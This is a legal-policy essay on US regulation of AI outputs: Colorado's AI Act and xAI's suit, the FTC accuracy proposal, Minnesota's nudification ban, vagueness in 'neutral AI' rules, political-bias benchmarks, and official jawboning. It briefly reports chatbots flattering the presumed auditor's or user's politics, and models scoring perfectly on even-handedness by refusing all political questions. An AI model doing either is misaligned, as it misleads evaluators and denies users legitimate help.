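According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions and relies on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Someone who gets an adverse decision can ask for an explanation and a meaningful human review.

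The new law removes the duty of care, but developers still have a legal reason to reduce bias. In April, Bloomberg Government reported that the governor's draft would make developers liable for discriminatory results if a customer had used the tool as designed. The enacted law keeps a version of this idea by dividing liability in state discrimination suits between developer and deployer according to fault. This rule is easier to defend than SB 24-205 because a developer pays only after someone proves unlawful discrimination. Even so, a cautious developer might make the same changes to its model as it would have under SB 24-205.

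xAI's suit remains open. The April order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session, and it gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. Colorado published an interim draft of the rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final rules only shortly before January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. As of November 16, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on the merits.

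Businesses will have new legal duties from January 1, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls "the real start of the compliance era" for automated decisions. But if the April order remains in place, the attorney general will not be able to enforce those duties until the court has ruled on xAI's motion. The order does not specify what happens if xAI does not file one.

An amended complaint would probably be quite different, because without the duty of care, xAI would have little basis for claiming that Colorado is changing Grok's opinions. xAI could still challenge the documentation rules as compelled speech, but courts often review factual disclosures leniently.

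### The federal argument about untruthful outputs

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. The order named Colorado's law and warned that the law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The theory assumes that a model trained on accurate data gives accurate answers. If those answers favor one group and a state penalizes the difference, the developer has a reason to alter them, which would make them less accurate. The FTC adds that altering them deceives customers who expected accuracy.

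Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that 10% of applicants in one group and 20% in another will default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above a fixed limit. The lender will probably refuse a larger share of the second group. A developer could equalize the refusal rates by lowering the second group's risk scores, but those scores would then understate the risk.

In other cases, removing bias makes a model more accurate. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The tool had accurately learned whom the company used to hire rather than who would be good at the job, so correcting that error would not have made it less truthful.

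Another problem with the theory is that Colorado's law covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. Under federal employment law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A lender with an accurate risk score could have made a similar argument. The law did not plainly require developers to distort accurate scores, though it might have encouraged some to do so out of caution.

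### What federal agencies have done

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the December order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department's statement on the Colorado suit did not mention the task force, but Cooper and colleagues thought the order could well have led to the department's intervention. The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws by March 11, 2026, but Cooper and colleagues found that the list had not appeared by late April.

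The FTC had to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices applies when state law leads developers to alter outputs. It proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, and took comments until July 31 (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026).

The proposal contains little evidence that anyone has been deceived in this way. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, 2026) pointed out that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The exception concerned a company's exaggerated claims about what its conversational tool could do. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) also found no example of a deceived consumer in the proposal, and criticized the agency for ignoring *Brown* and *Moody*.

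Groups that rarely agree opposed the FTC's policy statement on AI accuracy. The R Street Institute shares the agency's worry about conflicting state laws but opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government (*R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, 2026). Civil rights groups also asked the agency to withdraw the statement (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026).

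These critics have a good point about who decides what is accurate. If a model says that gun bans reduce murder, or that they don't, the FTC would have to choose between competing studies before it could call the answer distorted. An agency that punished developers for reaching the wrong conclusion about guns would be doing what the White House itself warned against in March 2026, when it wrote that AI "cannot become a vehicle for government to dictate right and wrong-think".

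The FTC has a stronger case when a company makes a specific false promise. If a developer advertises that it never adjusts answers for political reasons but secretly does, the agency can act against the false advertisement without deciding which answers are correct.

That narrower theory would do little to displace a law like Colorado's, because a developer can avoid deceiving customers by telling them what it has changed. SB 24-205 required developers to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination. A company that published an honest summary would have had a strong defense against a charge of secretly altering its model.

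### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's ban on nudification, HF 1606, regulates outputs much more directly than Colorado's law did. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this.

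The ban is content-based because it depends on what an image depicts, but it is viewpoint-neutral because it applies whether the image mocks or flatters the person. The harm also does not depend on any opinion the image expresses. A student whose classmates circulate a fake nude photograph of her suffers the same humiliation whatever they meant by it.

Some laws of this kind survive even strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on distributing private sexual images without consent because the state had a compelling interest in preventing severe harm and had drafted the law narrowly. The law punished people who intentionally distributed such images when they knew or should have known that the person shown did not consent.

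xAI argues that HF 1606 covers too much protected expression. A realistic nude image of a president might be crude political satire, for example. The company is not alone in its doubts. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has little sympathy for xAI or for nudification apps, also considers the law too broadly drafted.

Courts have ruled three times on whether the state may enforce the ban for now, without explaining whether it is constitutional. On July 31, 2026, the trial court denied a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited until three days before the law took effect to ask for one, according to AI Challenge Watch. Judge Donovan Frank then refused a preliminary injunction on September 4, again mainly because of the delay. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over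 xAI objection* (2026). On October 2, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction blocking the law during the litigation, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The Eighth Circuit gave no reasons. Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before granting such an injunction, so the judges may have found xAI's arguments substantial. But nobody can tell whether they were worried about satire, the size of the fines or something else.

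Minnesota's deepfake law imposes strict liability, so a company can be fined even if it did not know what a user was doing and had tried to prevent it. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable.

The classic case on this problem is *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had convicted a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proving that he knew what was in it. Obscenity has no First Amendment protection, but the Supreme Court still reversed the conviction, because a bookseller who faced punishment for any obscene book on his shelves would sell only books he had inspected, and customers would lose access to lawful books he had not inspected.

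An AI company faces a similar incentive on a much larger scale, since it cannot inspect every image before a user sees it. xAI says its image generator has "rigorous protections", and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them. Under strict liability, xAI could still be fined if one user succeeded. The safest response would be to refuse many lawful requests, such as edits to beach photographs or medical illustrations. xAI told the trial court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota.

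Minnesota can reasonably answer that a bookseller stocks what others have written, whereas xAI built the tool that makes the image and can test and redesign it. Minnesota's penalties are also civil, while Los Angeles prosecuted Smith for a crime. But a $500,000 fine for a single image could discourage lawful expression at least as much as a short jail sentence.

The legislature could reduce the problem by penalizing only companies that knew about the abuse or failed to take reasonable precautions. That would give developers some protection when a determined user defeated a good filter. But a reasonable-care standard, like the one in Colorado's original law, would leave them less certain what the state expected of them.

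## Whether a required value can be defined and measured

Developers can obey a law only if they can work out what it requires. That is hard with a phrase like "reasonable care", and harder with words like "neutral" and "truth-seeking", whose meaning people dispute even when they agree on the facts. A law that uses such words must satisfy the constitutional rule against vagueness, and whoever enforces it needs a way to tell which models comply.

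### The rule against vague laws

The due process rule on fair notice and arbitrary enforcement applies to crimes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains. It also applies to civil penalties, though usually less strictly. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech. The Free Speech Center explains that speakers who cannot tell what a law prohibits will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to.

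In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against Fox and ABC because the commission, which regulates broadcasting, had not given them fair notice of a change in policy. Cher and Nicole Richie had each sworn during live award shows on Fox, and ABC had briefly shown a nude actress in *NYPD Blue*. The commission had long tolerated isolated swear words, but after these broadcasts it adopted a stricter reading of its indecency rule and applied that reading to them. The commission objected that it had not fined Fox, but the Court replied that a past violation could increase a later fine. An AI regulator would likewise fail to give fair notice if it revised its test of neutrality in June and used the new test to punish answers from March.

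Laws do not have to be perfectly precise. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on noise near schools because it covered only deliberate interference with school activities. A year earlier, in *Coates v. Cincinnati*, the Court had struck down a ban on groups that behaved in a manner "annoying" to people passing on the sidewalk. A police officer can find out whether noise has stopped a class. Political slant is harder to establish because, like annoyance, it depends largely on who is judging.

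*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) concerned Minnesota's ban on wearing "political" badges or clothing at the polls. The word "political" is close in meaning to "ideological". The Court accepted the state's purpose but struck down the ban because election workers had no workable way to apply it. The state's own lawyer thought a shirt printed with the Second Amendment might break the rule, while one printed with the First Amendment would not. The Court relied on the First Amendment instead of due process, but it had the same concern about official discretion that arises in vagueness cases. In the suit over Florida's "Stop WOKE" law, the trial judge found the law vague, partly because it let employers discuss the listed ideas only in an "objective manner".

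### Applying the rule to the words in the federal order

The White House's purchasing order uses versions of all these terms. Courts tolerate looser wording when a government is deciding what to buy, so the terms would be hardest to defend if a legislature copied them into a law with penalties.

"Historical accuracy" is the most clearly defined of these values. Everyone would agree that a model is inaccurate if it gives the wrong year for the Battle of Gettysburg. But economists still disagree about whether the New Deal shortened the Depression, and a user who wants a picture of the Founding Fathers as they are cast in the musical *Hamilton* is not asking for accuracy.

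"Truth-seeking" is hard for an official to measure because it describes a motive or a method, and the official sees only a model's answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, thinks the principle is generally sound, especially its requirement that models admit uncertainty. But he criticizes its use of the word "objective" and would prefer a standard based on verifiability and openness about sources. A statute could follow that advice by requiring that any source a chatbot cites exist and support the claim. An official could check this without judging whether the claim is true.

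"Ideological" is the least definite term, because people mostly use it for views they reject. The order gives DEI as an example, but a vendor cannot tell from that whether enthusiasm for free markets also counts. The R Street Institute objected to the undefined terms. Three months after the order, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter post whose writer also worked on a large study of slant, notes that the administration had offered no guidance on how to measure bias.

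### Strong and weak neutrality

Rozenshtein distinguishes two meanings of "neutral". Strong neutrality would mean having no standpoint at all, which is impossible for a model because each choice of training data and feedback builds in some values. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, and add that staying silent does not make a model neutral. If a statute required strong neutrality, every developer would violate it, and officials could choose which ones to pursue.

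Weak neutrality means a model should not take firm, unsolicited stances on contested social and political questions, at least without telling the user it is doing so. Most people can tell an open-minded conversation partner from an activist, and Rozenshtein thinks a government may reasonably prefer to buy a model that acts like the former. He was not proposing a rule for every chatbot on the market, and the definition has gaps that would matter in such a rule.

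One gap is that the word "contested" is open to interpretation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), a study of how chatbots answer political questions, treated abortion and Catalan independence as contested, and climate change and Nazism as settled. An administration that doubted climate science could reclassify climate change as contested without changing the statute. The meaning of "unsolicited" is also uncertain. If a user asks whether to vote for a school tax, a model that recommends voting yes has arguably only done what the user asked, and it could recommend the same party's position every time. Weak neutrality also does not rule out unequal help. A model could write a good essay for one side on request and a poor one for the other without volunteering an opinion.

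Developers also cannot tell from the word "neutral" how to comply. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including refusing political questions and presenting several reasonable views. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that they tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. Refusing scored 100% for safety but poorly for usefulness, while presenting several views was fairer but risked giving people too much to read. A legislature that wrote only "neutral" would leave the choice of method to whoever enforced the law.

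A narrower rule could be precise enough. For example, a statute could forbid chatbots from recommending a candidate unless the user asks. That rule would be clear, but it would still regulate political speech based on its content.

### How researchers measure slant

Developers mostly test their models with other models as judges. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair asking for help from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. The judge decided whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, which could have biased the scores, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of individual pairs. Human graders in a similar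 exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested models on about 500 questions, worded from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The grader penalized five faults, including voicing personal political opinions and amplifying the user's slant. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of GPT-4o and o3. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so they would fail a law that required a perfect score.

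These tests reward different behavior. A model that wrote equally angry speeches for both parties could score well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's judge might mark it down for inflaming the user.

Other researchers ask the public. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Both findings could be correct, since most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, but a company and a regulator could each cite whichever finding supported its position.

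*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that gets the highest equal approval from both sides of an issue. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts on 20 issues. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
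| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers had the smallest gap, but partly because its leanings canceled out. The answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. The two-sided answers did best overall, though not with everyone. One participant rejected an answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

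A regulator could also compare models with voters, but would then have to decide which voters count. *IssueBench* (2025), which uses realistic writing requests, found models much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. But every model opposed the death penalty, on which Democrats were almost evenly split.

Questionnaires are the easiest method to use, but their results are also the easiest to challenge. The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, places people on an economic and a social scale. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that rewording the prompt significantly changed models' scores. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tried 300 set-ups on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models and found that the language and the answer format also affected the results.

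Who appears to be asking has an even larger effect. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the prompt presented the asker as a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic. A questionnaire may therefore partly measure how a model answers a presumed academic.

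Questionnaire answers may also fail to predict how a model treats concrete proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire, and they agreed most with parties on the left. He then had eight leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and most of them came closest to centrist or center-right parties. Grok 4.20 voted no 45 times, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. This is a strong preference for leaving things as they are, though it might look neutral on a left–right scale.

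### The same answers with two different scores

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measurement of even-handedness can depend on the judge. Eleven models argued for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages, and several judge models graded the same 2,419 pairs of answers under the same written instructions. Gemini 3 Flash graded 85.9% of the pairs as even-handed, leaving about 341 uneven, while GPT-5.4-mini graded 97.2% as even-handed, leaving about 68.

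Suppose one company's chatbot had produced all these answers, and a statute required a score of 90%. The company would fail with the Gemini judge and pass with the GPT judge. If the statute instead imposed a $20,000 penalty for each uneven pair, the amount Colorado's original AI law set per violation, the company would owe about $6.8 million with the Gemini judge or $1.4 million with the GPT judge.

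The judges disagreed mainly about what counts as helping. A model asked to argue against a policy might list the arguments and then rebut each one. Gemini tended to treat this as a failure to help, while GPT accepted it because the answer had substance. Amayuelas and colleagues checked 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11, so Gemini's score is probably closer to what the instructions intended. But a developer could have read the instructions the other way in good faith. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes gave credit to answers that merely called an issue complex.

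The judges did agree that the models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. A developer can therefore use this kind of test to decide where to look for problems, even though its overall score is too unstable to justify a fine.

### Notice, fit and penalties

Without a named judge and a fixed set of questions, a developer could not know before release whether its model was legal. But if the state named a commercial model as the judge, one company's product would decide whether its competitors had broken the law. Judge models also make mistakes. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labeled neutral news articles as left-leaning. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average rating from three judge models correlated only moderately with human ratings of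 slant (0.63 on 100 answers).

Under strict or intermediate scrutiny, the state would also have to show that its test fits its aim. If the aim is to stop chatbots from manipulating voters, a multiple-choice quiz is weak evidence because voters rarely use chatbots that way. An average score can also hide the most worrying behavior. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed different politics before asking a question. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and almost never for anyone else, while GPT echoed the user's side. A single bias score would not have shown that a newer version of Grok stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but kept accommodating conservatives.

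Penalties make these errors more serious. An intent requirement can help, because people are less likely to break a law unknowingly if it covers only deliberate acts. The federal order includes one by referring to judgments that developers "intentionally encode". But a score measures only how a model behaves, and a slant may come from the training text without anyone choosing it. To prove intent, an agency would need training instructions or internal messages. A developer that had secretly trained its model to praise one political party would have little chance of winning a vagueness claim, because under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) someone whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot argue that it is vague as applied to others.

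A chatbot can also score well on even-handedness by refusing to discuss politics. Amayuelas and colleagues told their judges to count a pair as even-handed if the model refuses both requests, so a chatbot that declined every political question would score 100%.

### Whether published audits could solve the problem

A state could answer many of these objections by publishing its criteria. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a system that sorts prompts by type, such as factual questions, requests to argue one side, questions with false premises and questions about what someone should do. Each type has its own named rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail. *NewsBench* (2026) uses the same approach, with about 300 expert-labeled answers to calibrate its AI judge and about 160 new ones to test it. A developer that received such rules in advance would have difficulty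 claiming that it didn't know what "neutral" meant.

The state could also fix the version of the judge model, apply new criteria only to later releases, and impose no penalty unless human reviewers confirmed the result. It would need to keep the test questions secret, or developers could train their models specifically to pass them. Developers need not lose fair notice if the state publishes its criteria, just as driving examiners publish what they look for without announcing the route.

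These measures would remove much of the vagueness, but they would make the free-speech problem easier to see. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* does not claim that its definitions of neutrality are the only or best ones, and both systems cover only the American left and right. A state that required either system would be imposing its own editorial policy. Even a clear rule can be unconstitutional, as the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette* was.

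## When officials press a developer without passing a law

Officials can sometimes change how a chatbot answers without a statute, through a letter or a private meeting, if the company believes that they could hurt its business. This informal pressure is called jawboning. The First Amendment leaves the government free to express its own opinions, so an official may criticize a company harshly and urge it to change. But it bars her from coercing the company into suppressing speech that the state could not lawfully ban.

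### *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of "objectionable" publications that it considered harmful to young people. The commission could not prosecute anyone, but it told the distributor that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general and that local police had the lists. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor withdrew the books, and their publishers sued. The commission argued that it had only advised booksellers of their legal rights. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and had not complied voluntarily.

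The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. Some of it was illegal because it covered people who deliberately committed crimes with their guns. In February 2018 a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, Vullo then met executives of Lloyd's, one of the insurers, and raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in pursuing these violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

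In April she sent letters to insurers and banks that "encouraged" them to review their ties to the NRA. Within weeks, two of the NRA's insurance partners admitted violations and agreed to pay fines of $7 million and $1.3 million.

A federal appeals court had considered these events separately and found each acceptable, viewing the letters as even-handed in tone and the meeting as ordinary law enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that a polite letter means something different to a company whose regulator has just offered it a deal. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's account was true.

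Two parts of the ruling matter for AI companies. First, an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Second, Vullo could not defend herself by showing that the insurance was illegal, because she could enforce insurance law but not use it to punish the NRA's advocacy. An attorney general with a sound consumer-protection case against a developer would face the same limit.

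The NRA's victory did not lead to damages. In July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

### The factors courts weigh

Many courts use four factors to separate persuasion from coercion:

- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the company
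- whether the company perceived a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. The commission in *Bantam Books* lost even though it had no power to punish anyone, but an official's power usually matters a great deal. The Court remarked in *Vullo* that a group in New York would react differently to a stern letter from the local federal prosecutor than to one from a school board in another state. The company's reaction is also evidence. In *Vullo*, minutes of a Lloyd's board meeting recorded that the investigation had turned guns into a regulatory and legal matter for the company.

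Justice Gorsuch warned in a concurrence that the factors are only guideposts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press finds that lower courts still struggle to apply *Bantam Books* even after *Vullo*. The committee had urged the Court not to draw the line so broadly that it would discourage legitimate communication.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, because the government coerces people whenever it enforces a valid law. A court must also ask what the official forced the company to do, and whether that infringed someone's freedom of speech. In an AI case, the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are protected speech. If they are not, an official who coerces a developer into changing them may not have violated the First Amendment.

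### Why the challengers lost in *Murthy*

The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, had plenty of evidence of pressure. During the pandemic, White House officials repeatedly pushed Facebook to remove posts that discouraged vaccination. One official, complaining about a post that was still up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". White House spokespeople also raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and platforms' legal protections. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of officials and agencies, and a trial judge ordered much of the government to stop pressuring platforms.

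The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a federal court requires to hear a case. Platforms had moderated false health claims for years before the officials got involved, and they sometimes refused the officials' requests. A deleted post might therefore reflect the platform's own judgment.

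A plaintiff who blames the government for a deletion must show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's own posts on it. Most of the plaintiffs failed because the dates or the platforms did not match. Three doctors had faced restrictions in 2020, before the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began talking to the platforms involved. Two of them relied on restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but could point only to the White House's messages with Facebook. The activist Jill Hines came closest, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before nearly all of its contacts with the officials.

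Because Hines wanted an injunction instead of damages, she also had to show that the harm would probably happen again. By the time she sued in 2022, the contacts had become much less frequent. And if Facebook had adopted a policy under pressure, it could keep that policy after the pressure stopped, so an order against the officials might not restore any posts. Someone who sues for damages doesn't have to show that the harm will recur, but must still prove who caused it.

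The lawsuit continued after the Supreme Court's ruling and ended in a settlement. The parties signed a ten-year *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, 2026) on March 23, 2026. It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. Judge Terry Doughty approved it, according to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*. By mid-May, the Justice Department (2026) had also settled a related suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

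The decree does little for AI companies or their users. It covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, and only content that the plaintiffs post there. Only the plaintiffs can enforce it. If an agency breaks the rule, the judge can order it to retract the offending statement but cannot impose a fine. The government admitted nothing, and the decree does not bind other courts. It does contain a workable definition of a threat, which is an "adverse legal, regulatory, or economic government sanction" that depends on whether the company suppresses speech. Officials may still call a post wrong or pass on information that a platform can use as it likes.

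### Missouri's letters about rankings of presidents

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, pressed AI companies while his office was suing over federal pressure on social media. A conservative group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey's office wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) argued that the ranking ignored "objective historical facts", such as Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

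Bailey threatened Microsoft in two passages. He wrote that the company's activities "fall squarely within my authority" under Missouri's consumer-protection law, and he suggested that disregarding the facts "may take your company out of the 'safe harbor' of immunity" that federal law gives publishers. He asked for "voluntary compliance" with a demand for documents, including all records of why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavorably.

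Three of the four factors favor a developer here. Bailey could investigate and sue under the consumer law, so he had much more direct power than the commission in *Bantam Books*. He mentioned two possible consequences. His tone was accusatory, and the word "voluntary" would not help him much, since Vullo's letters also only "encouraged" insurers to act.

His reference to immunity was weaker than it sounds. He apparently meant Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law does not require those services to be neutral, and a state attorney general cannot withdraw its protection. That protection might not cover text generated by a company's own model, whatever political views the text expresses.

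The remaining factor, the companies' reaction, is harder to assess. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked about the letters for *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. No company publicly said it had changed an answer. Bailey could also argue that he only asked questions and never told anyone to move Trump up the list. But he announced the letters by promising to fight a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President", which makes it hard to believe he was neutral about the answer.

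Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law does not let him threaten an investigation to change how companies' products discuss Trump. That seems right under *Vullo*. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a political opinion, and an official who disputes it can publish his own.

A developer might be able to challenge an official's demand in court before the state sues. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Texas investigation of Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. The group had reported that X placed companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts, and the Texas attorney general had responded by demanding documents under the state's consumer law. The court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company that received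 a formal demand after its model gave an answer officials disliked could make a similar claim, if a court accepted that the answer was protected speech.

Missouri never sued any of the four companies over the rankings, according to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, and Bailey has since left office. FIRE thinks the letters put considerable pressure on OpenAI anyway.

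### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon and other companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Platformer called these requests subpoenas, but the committee did not label them that way in its own list. The difference matters because defying a subpoena, unlike ignoring a letter, can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress.

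OpenAI received a subpoena that November, as Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported. Jordan wanted to know how the company had dealt with foreign governments whose rules on disinformation and harmful content might affect American users. In March 2026 he wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, reminding them that the subpoenas "require the companies to produce communications with foreign censors", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). By then, companies had handed over thousands of documents.

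A subpoena clearly carries a legal threat, but Jordan used his to get documents, not to change a model's answers, and his stated aim was to expose pressure by other governments. A developer would have trouble showing that this was coercion under *Vullo*. It would also have trouble getting a court to intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that judges may not block a congressional subpoena that serves a legitimate legislative purpose, even if the target says it violates the First Amendment.

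Document demands can still influence a company. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main goal of letters like Bailey's. If internal emails show employees mocking conservatives, an official can publish them and demand new policies. Platformer describes this as Jordan's usual method.

Individual members of Congress have less power. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Amazon to complain that its algorithms were promoting a book with misinformation about COVID-19. The book's authors and publisher sued her. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court treated her letter as persuasion, partly because one senator cannot punish a company by herself.

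Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, was in a similar position when she wrote to Google on October 30, 2025. Google's Gemma model had invented criminal allegations against her, and Blackburn (2025) expressed "profound concern and outrage". The day before, she had raised a related complaint at a Senate hearing on how the government had jawboned technology companies into silencing Americans. Google then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, but kept it available to programmers by other means. Three weeks later, she sent a second letter complaining that Google had not given her a meaningful answer, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

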